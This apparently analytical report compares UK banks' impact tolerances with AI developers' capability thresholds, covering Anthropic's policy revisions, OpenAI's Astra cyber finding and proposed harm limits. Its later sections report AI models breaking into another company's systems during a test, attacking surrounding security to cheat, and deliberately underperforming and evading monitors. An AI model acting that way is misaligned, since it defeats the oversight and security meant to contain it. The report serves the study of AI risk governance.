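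By contrast, the better firms had deliberately run tests that exceeded their tolerances and recorded longer-term plans to fix the weaknesses. They also wrote down their assumptions and recovery times so the board could see how much confidence a result deserved. After a cyber stress test, the Bank of England and the PRA told the largest firms to look beyond their own recovery and consider how their decisions during a disruption might affect financial stability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025).

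### Why is it hard to measure the effect?

The rules apply to every UK bank and building society, so there are no exempt UK banks to compare them with. The committee's figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because it asked for only about two years of data, all from between the first deadline in March 2022 and the final one in March 2025. Even with earlier figures, a rise in the number of customers affected might partly reflect the growing use of banking apps.

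Banks also count failures differently. In February 2025 Barclays reported 33 incidents over two years, and 15 of them had disrupted channels such as the app or phone line for a total of 93 hours. Six weeks later, Maru told the committee that only nine of the 15, lasting 59 hours, were "major" on the basis other banks had used. He also cut the compensation estimate for those two years from up to £5 million to about £102,000. The BBC had added the earlier estimate to the cost of the January outage and reported that Barclays might pay up to £12.5 million. The correction lowers that maximum to about £7.6 million.

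A large outage can be missing from the count, as one at TSB was. On 28 February 2025, about 30% of attempts to log in to TSB failed. Problems began at about 7am, and service did not return to normal until 2pm. TSB (2025) estimated that up to 250,000 customers might have been affected. But the outage did not meet the criterion for a major payments incident, so TSB left it out of the total it gave the committee of 11 incidents and 35.5 hours over two years.

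Compensation is also a poor measure of harm, because it depends on how many customers complain and how a bank treats them. TSB waited for customers to complain and paid £12,439 for the February outage, whereas Barclays searched its own records for some of the customers it owed money. Nationwide and HSBC had outages on the same day as TSB, but the amounts paid can't show which bank's customers suffered most. Nationwide paid £84,341, while HSBC expected to pay £1,250, according to Vixio (2025), a regulatory news service.

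The largest gap in the evidence is that firms set their own tolerances for disruption and do not have to publish them. Customers and MPs can see an outage but not the tolerance for the service, while supervisors can see both but publish mainly general findings. The public therefore cannot calculate how often banks have exceeded their tolerances, which would be the most direct measure of whether they are meeting the standard.

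### The main criticisms

*Generous tolerances.* A bank that sets a long tolerance can meet the standard without improving its service. Of the 15 Barclays incidents from 2023 to early 2025, nine would have exceeded a tolerance of two hours, the length the FCA used in its electronic wallet example. Three would have exceeded a 12-hour tolerance, and none would have exceeded a 24-hour one. The comparison is rough because the incidents affected different services and many were partial failures.

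Regulators answer that a tolerance is not a target for everyday service, and that supervisors can challenge one set too high. But supervisors can't easily judge whether a tolerance is too long if the firm hasn't explained what would happen when time ran out, and the FCA was still asking some firms for clearer explanations in 2026.

A firm can produce maps, test plans and a long self-assessment without becoming much better at recovering. Documents alone offered TSB little protection in 2018. Its board had a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready to switch systems, but the memo's summary of the tests did not explicitly state that nobody had tested the two data centres together.

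The FCA tried to prevent the new rules from having the same result by warning firms before the 2025 deadline not to treat resilience as "tick-box regulatory compliance". Its later findings show that the problem remains at some firms. HFW reports that the FCA found boards with limited understanding of operational resilience or limited commitment to it, and unclear records of what they had approved. A representative of BCS, the professional body for IT, told the BBC that traditional banks had not invested enough in modernising their systems. If that is right, better documentation would help banks find the weaknesses in old systems, but they would still have to pay to replace them.

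Firms have poor visibility of their suppliers, which were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA between 2022 and 2023. Regulators reply that firms remain responsible for their suppliers, and the FCA says that some firms have tested together with them. But even a large bank may not be able to make a cloud provider change its systems. The government has partly accepted this point. In 2025 the Treasury told the BBC that it was working with the financial authorities to regulate suppliers.

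### Which parts of the method have worked?

The rules have changed how firms prepare. Many have mapped their services in more detail, and some have invested in backup facilities. The FCA says that preparing for the rules made many firms rethink their risks. TSB, whose systems failed in 2018, invested £23 million in their resilience in 2024, up from £15 million the year before, but it did not say how much of the increase was due to the rules.

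The evidence is strongest for mapping, because the FCA saw it help firms during the CrowdStrike outage. The evidence for testing is also good where firms have made their scenarios severe enough to find a breaking point, but some firms have claimed success without testing that severely.

The evidence for impact tolerances themselves is weaker. They give boards and supervisors a definite standard, and TSB's failure shows the danger of planning only for problems that staff can fix quickly. But there is no public evidence that most firms have set their tolerances at the right point, or that the tolerances have reduced harm to customers. The method is least proven for severe cyber attacks and supplier failures, which the FCA has doubts about and which could do the most damage.

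## How do AI capability thresholds work, and what has happened when models reached them?

A capability threshold should take effect before a model has done any harm, unlike a bank's impact tolerance, which matters once a service has failed. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their most serious thresholds, so there is now some evidence of what developers do when that happens.

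### From a threat to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat, such as a small group that wants to release a biological weapon, and asks what prevents that group from succeeding today. If the main obstacle is a lack of expertise, the developer sets a threshold that describes a model's ability to supply it. Staff and outside experts test new models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the testers cannot rule it out, the developer applies safeguards against the threat before releasing the model or, for the most serious dangers, before developing it further.

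Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a real attacker kill thousands of people, so developers instead give it questions and practical tasks, and ask experts to judge how much the results would help an attacker. Cyber security is easier to test realistically than biology, because a model can attack real software inside a closed system. Even so, someone has to judge how dangerous a model with a high score is. A low score also needs interpreting, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

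Anthropic at first relied on tests chosen in advance. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that approach in October 2024 because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company then had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

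Executives make the final decision at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

### The current thresholds

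Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
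| New types of chemical or biological weapon | The model replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, extended to well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Publish the systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring, and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
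| Automated research | AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and better internal attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, but it does not guarantee this. On automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry.

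That last threshold contains the policy's only numerical test. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

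Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold increase in scale. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, which a developer that has doubled its rate achieves in one year. Doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

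The company compares the new rate with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest rate it has observed under those conditions over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count a steady or slowing rate of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then speed up the work again. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

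OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguards during development matter because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could do damage during a test.

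OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical for cyber security. A model meets it by doing either of the following:

- finding unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and developing working attacks on them, without human help
- devising and carrying out a new kind of cyber attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

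Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. One level was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company also described an early approach to models that might undermine human control. It runs early warning tests so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a level.

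### Why did Anthropic stop promising acceptable risk?

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment and the company's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund explain and assess the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

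Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to society depends on the actions of every leading developer. If it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, the company can say that risk across the industry is high and still proceed, as long as it explains why. Anthropic came to see fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the highest levels of security against theft were not currently possible.

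The argument about competitors is most convincing when another company's model could cause the same harm anyway, and much weaker when a developer is clearly ahead. The policy reflects this. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

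The rewrite weakened some promises about future safeguards but did not lower any existing ones. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from such a model to acceptable levels.

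Williams and Freund thought losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a clear promise would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly government action, while admitting high risk in a report and defending the release would draw less. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They argued that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, and that if competition was the real problem, it should have been pressing harder for regulation.

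Their overall verdict was still fairly favourable. The old promise had always been conditional, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and a new public roadmap of safety goals. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

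The financial rules make no such allowance for competition, so a bank has to stay within its impact tolerance whether or not its rivals can stay within theirs. It can accept this more easily because the same regulators supervise those rivals, whereas Anthropic had no comparable assurance about its competitors.

### The precautionary safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its stronger set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it had ruled this out for earlier models and could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

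The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company also controls which trusted users can work without the classifiers, pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, gathers intelligence on threats and uses additional security measures against theft.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the people the company had to guard against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely effective jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the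 timing made the change harder for outsiders to trust.

It is impossible to know whether the safeguards have prevented an attack, but they took effect without proof that the model was dangerous, which a developer might have needed months to obtain. Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving them.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of new test results.

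The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model weights. The company also began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and could call in security staff to interrupt dangerous activity.

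OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents built on its models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber security test. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

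The threshold was not the only cause of these delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The threshold finding led more directly to the special controls on Astra, including a requirement to monitor all its tool use. Some of the stricter security rules also applied to other cyber-related work. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large training run ten days later.

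By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

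Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's protections as soon as the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user complete control of the operating system. These results are examples of the ability that the threshold describes, which a score on exam questions would not be.

OpenAI released the model two days later, on 3 September, as GPT-6 Astra, after it had decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber security work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some agencies and businesses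 from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

The safeguards addressed misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

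OpenAI released the model only 27 days after the first warning. The short gap doesn't by itself show carelessness, because OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High, and it had involved outside testers. But the company decided for itself how dangerous the model was and how much protection was enough.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. It also says that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI emphasises that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor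 to break safety restrictions. Even so, developers cannot be sure which thresholds a model has crossed unless they can detect when it is deliberately underperforming.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

It took much longer to settle whether Anthropic had met its automated research threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two.

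*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate, with a central value just under two. Anthropic thought this value was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

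METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published a broader study on the same day in November. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the acceleration could have been modest or well beyond the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published study that Anthropic had already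 crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic had been fairly confident that factors other than AI caused an earlier acceleration in 2025. If so, that faster pace may belong in the baseline, so progress would have to be faster still to count as double. If AI did contribute significantly, the correct baseline is lower, and Anthropic could have met the threshold sooner.

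The company's position changed over about two weeks, as it revised the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
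- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The finding did not refer to any model already in use. A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In its assessment before the release, METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

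Counting expected progress makes sense because test results show how well past research went, so a developer that waits for them will notice an acceleration late. Forecasts give it more time, but they are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

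Readers learned of Anthropic's finding from a document written for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. OpenAI, by contrast, had told the public about Astra within a day.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its own plan calls for better security, closer monitoring of AI development, alignment tests and Risk Reports. Whether a delay is mandatory would depend on the conditions about competitors.

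### The pauses announced on 30 November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays less than three weeks after the finding. These were separate decisions, though some reports treated them as one.

- Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- It had limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
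- It had put back the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and protect the model weights.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the first two decisions. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports the training delay and a warning that it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

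The pause on releases is close to what the designers of thresholds intended. Anthropic compared its safeguards with what stronger models would need, found them inadequate and held the models back. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's policy did not require the delay either. In it, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing in situations its formal commitments do not cover.

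Anthropic paused nine months after removing its promise to do so. This supports the view that a developer can act responsibly without a binding rule. It also means nobody outside the company could have insisted on the pause, or can stop Anthropic from ending it early.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to slow down. He did not want to rely on voluntary action alone, so he proposed principles for legislation. One option he favoured was to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Such a law would restore something like Anthropic's old promise and also apply it to the company's competitors, which fits Anthropic's reasoning in February.

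Another proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that some accused it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. These researchers are unlikely to be satisfied by a two-week wait and a six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that a short safety delay need not be commercially disastrous, although a single morning's trading is weak evidence.

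### Do thresholds work as triggers?

Thresholds seem to work best when a test closely resembles the harm. OpenAI could examine the attacks Astra had built and see that they matched its definition of Critical. Anthropic had to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, and experts with access to much of the same evidence disagreed. A misaligned system that could secretly sabotage its developer's research may be even harder to identify, since it might also interfere with the tests.

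Developers can partly avoid the problem by applying safeguards when they cannot rule a capability out, before they have a firm finding, as Anthropic did in May 2025 and OpenAI did in August 2026. A company that does this may restrict a harmless model and frustrate legitimate users. That drawback is probably acceptable for biological weapons, but it is harder to judge for cyber security, where the same ability helps people repair systems.

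Even a cautious developer can respond late when a model reaches a threshold. METR's review appeared almost four months after the date when, in METR's view, Anthropic's models might already have crossed the research threshold. Employees may use a powerful model for some time before its release, including to help build the next one. A safeguard that applies only at release does not address harm during that period. OpenAI's Critical level does cover development, but the company discovered Astra's abilities after work with the model had begun and had to move that work to safer systems.

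A developer also can't write a threshold for a threat it hasn't thought of. Anthropic's policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, but the February rewrite removed its references to them without explanation. Williams and Freund suggested that the company might no longer have expected such attacks to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI paused work because of a model's cyber abilities. Anthropic still had cyber safeguards outside its policy, but the policy had no threshold that would have required a similar response.

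The frequent changes are the most serious weakness. In 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025, it dropped its original commitment to define each new safety level before its models reached it, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. It revised the definition of the automated research threshold in February, April and July 2026, and announced in November that it had met the threshold.

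Some of these changes were sensible, and some made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. But the company made many of the changes when a threshold was close. By then it had learned the most about the problem, but it also had the most to gain from a weaker rule, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two motivated a change. A bank can also revise its impact tolerances, but the regulator's definition of what those tolerances must protect stays the same.

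However, thresholds have led companies to spend money and accept delays. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it reported "great cost and delays" from stricter security. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in the months before the November announcement and was moving more than 100 others. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei also said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months.

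It is difficult to say how much of this the thresholds caused, because the Hugging Face incident, public criticism and commercial concerns about hacking could have led to some of the same measures. The evidence is clearer for one roadmap goal in Anthropic's plan for the automated research threshold. The company aimed to become better at finding jailbreaks in its own weapons classifiers than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with its paid programmes for outsiders.

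Thresholds also produced public warnings. Almost four weeks before customers could use Astra, OpenAI told governments and security specialists that a new level of cyber capability might be close. Without a definition of Critical, it might have described Astra only as a large improvement. Outsiders could hold the company to that definition, and the company had to act before anyone had used the model in an attack.

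The Critical threshold is less useful after release. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, so classifiers, account checks and monitoring had to handle such requests. The threshold determined when OpenAI needed these additional safeguards, but it did not limit how long an attack that got past all of them could continue.

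## What would an impact tolerance look like for an AI developer?

A bank usually harms people when its service stops, but an AI developer can do more harm by keeping its service running. In late December 2025, the social media platform X gave users a one-click way to edit posted images with xAI's tool Grok. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The campaign group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, included people in swimwear in its definition, and didn't assess consent, so the number of victims is uncertain.

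A limit on downtime would not have covered this problem, because the harm came from what the feature produced while it was working. Musk's companies restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on using it to undress people in images on 14 January. Even a one-day deadline for fixing the problem would have allowed about 274,000 images at the average rate. A time limit is therefore of little use here unless someone has also worked out how much harm the service does per hour.

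A bank has good reason to end an outage quickly, because customers complain and it may lose business, but an AI developer may have less reason to withdraw a harmful feature if it is popular. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk praised X's growth in users during the episode. Oregon and Virginia have since sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and allege that Grok's weaker safeguards were a deliberate attempt to attract users.

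Impact tolerances could apply to AI in two ways. A bank, hospital or other organisation that uses a model can protect the services that rely on it by planning for the model to fail, as it would with any other supplier. The developer can also protect anyone the AI might hurt by setting a harm limit, which is a maximum level of harm from a single failure that the developer must be able to stay within.

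### Planning for a model to fail

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sets out a method for organisations that use AI, particularly UK financial firms. Shelby argues that most AI laws and standards concern whether a system is safe, fair and transparent, whereas resilience rules concern whether a service continues when the system fails. A firm could use an accurate, well-documented model that met every requirement of the EU's AI Act and still be unable to serve its customers if the supplier withdrew the model.

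The firm first lists every AI component that each important business service relies on, including components in software it has bought. Shelby warns that these lists are often incomplete because teams add AI to their work without recording it. The firm then judges how critical each component is and what would happen without it. Another model might take over, or the service might continue in a reduced form, for instance with staff doing the work by hand. Shelby calls a component "irreducible" if neither is possible.

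| Importance to the service | Alternative if the AI fails | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | Seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and try to create an alternative |
| High | Another model or a reduced service | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the switch |
| Low | None | Monitor the component and make sure it doesn't gradually take on a critical role |
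| Low | Another model | Apply standard monitoring and controls on changes |

Next, the firm extends its impact tolerance to cover wrong output as well as missing output. Shelby gives the example of a lender that moves into a new market, where its credit-scoring model slowly becomes less accurate. The model still scores every application on time, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running would miss the problem. The PRA already treats a service that users cannot rely on as disrupted, but a firm can't apply that rule until it notices the errors. Shelby therefore wants firms to watch for changes in a model's input data, check its output against cases with known answers, and decide in advance how inaccurate the model can become before they treat it as failed.

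The firm also needs a fallback that works. Companies often say that people will take over if the AI fails, but Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm no longer has the staff or skills to use it. A bank with an AI customer-service assistant can return to its call centre only if it has kept enough staff there. A bank that replaces fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model may need to keep the old rules up to date. Firms have to test these arrangements, because the people a written plan relies on may have left.

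Finally, the firm adds up its reliance on each AI provider. One provider might supply the customer-service assistant, some office tools and a system for checking new customers' documents. Each may be non-critical on its own, but the firm could lose them all at once. Shelby suggests assessing such a provider as a possible critical third party, a supplier that UK authorities may oversee directly because its failure could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it.

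This part of the comparison with banking is fairly straightforward, because the regulated firm and its duties stay the same. The main practical difficulty, which Shelby acknowledges, is that a firm can't see inside a model it uses over the internet, and the provider may change the model without notice. The firm also can't tell how many others rely on the same provider. The three cases in the paper are illustrations, so they don't show how well the method works.

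Even if the method works well, it does little for people outside the service. A bank could switch smoothly to another supplier while the faulty model continued to harm people elsewhere. Only the developer can limit that harm across all the model's users.

### What should a harm limit cover?

A developer first has to decide which of its activities need a limit, and it should choose them according to who could be harmed. If it listed only services to outside users, as banks do, it would leave out the AI agents that write code for its own staff, even though an agent with internet access could damage a stranger's computer system. Three obvious candidates for a limit are public access to its models, its internal agents and its custody of model weights.

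| Activity | People at risk | What the developer could count | How it could contain a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access to a model | Users, and people they target or depict | People affected or harmful outputs | Disable a feature, restrict access or restore an earlier version |
| Internal agents | Owners of outside systems, and people whose data those systems hold | Systems entered or records exposed | Stop the agents and cancel their passwords and permissions |
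| Custody of model weights | Anyone whom a thief could use the model to harm | Copies or parts of the weights that leave the company | Cut the connection before the thief has a complete copy |

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that most risk management was developed to protect a specific person or company, whereas the harm from a terrorist's use of AI would fall on society. A developer that considered only its own losses would probably set its impact tolerance too high.

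It is also hard to predict how people will use a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls, address this problem in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). They recommend studying representative uses as well as the worst imaginable ones, because minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. Harm limits could cover such cases, which capability thresholds for weapons or cyber attacks would miss.

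The next choice is what to count, which should ideally be something that happens to people and that the developer can observe while the failure continues. Harmful outputs are relatively easy to count, but one may hurt nobody while another hurts hundreds of people. Counting the people depicted in abusive images, or whose records an agent has exposed, comes closer to measuring the harm. A developer would need separate limits for different kinds of harm, since there is no agreed way to add a leaked address to a serious injury. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in comparing widespread distress with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant, and regard it as a question of social values.

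A developer could set the number using the FCA's reasoning about intolerable harm. It would imagine a failure affecting more and more people and look for the point at which nobody could repair the damage. For example, if an agent exposed people's passwords, the developer might be able to warn a few hundred of them before criminals used the passwords, but not a few million. The limit would have to be lower than the number of people it could help in time.

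A limit of 500 people harmed specifies how well the developer must be able to respond after prevention has failed. It does not permit harm to 500 people, because the law still applies from the first victim and the developer should still try to have none. For some harms, such as sexual images of real children, even one case is intolerable. No response after the event can meet a limit of zero, so the developer has to rely on prevention.

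The developer also has to define what counts as a single failure. If thousands of people use the same jailbreak, the developer should count all the resulting harm as one failure until it has fixed the vulnerability. Otherwise it could divide one large failure into thousands of small ones, each within the limit.

### Turning the limit into a deadline

Once a developer has chosen a measure, it can estimate the most harm that a failure could do:

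**Harm ≤ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to contain) + irreversible harm after containment**

The rate is the highest the developer expects during the failure, and the time runs from when the harm starts, even if nobody has noticed it. The last term covers further harm that neither the developer nor the authorities can stop or undo. For example, people who have already downloaded abusive images can keep sharing them after the developer has disabled the tool.

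The same formula gives the time available for a response:

**Time available = (harm limit − irreversible harm after containment) ÷ rate of harm**

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update at 6pm on a Friday, and the model starts to produce 40 harmful outputs an hour. Staff notice at midnight on Saturday, 30 hours later. The executive who can restrict the model decides to do so at 8am on Sunday, and engineers finish restoring the previous version at noon. By then the failure has lasted 42 hours, and the model has produced 40 × 42 = 1,680 harmful outputs.

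If the harm limit is 500, the developer has 500 ÷ 40 = 12.5 hours, so it must contain the failure by 6:30am on Saturday. An instant decision and an instant repair would not have been enough, because the model had already produced 1,200 harmful outputs when staff noticed. The developer would have to improve detection first. One possible plan is:

| Stage | Original response | Improved response |
|---|---|---|
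| Detect | 30 hours | 8 hours |
| Decide | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Contain | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Total time | 42 hours | 11 hours |
| Harmful outputs at 40 an hour | 1,680 | 440 |

The improved plan works only if little harm continues after containment. If people shared saved copies and caused another 100 cases of harm, the total would be 540. The developer would then have (500 − 100) ÷ 40 = 10 hours, an hour less than its plan needs. If the harm after containment could reach 500 by itself, no response would be fast enough.

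The rate may also rise as people tell each other about a jailbreak. If it starts at *r* an hour and doubles every *D* hours, the total after *T* hours is:

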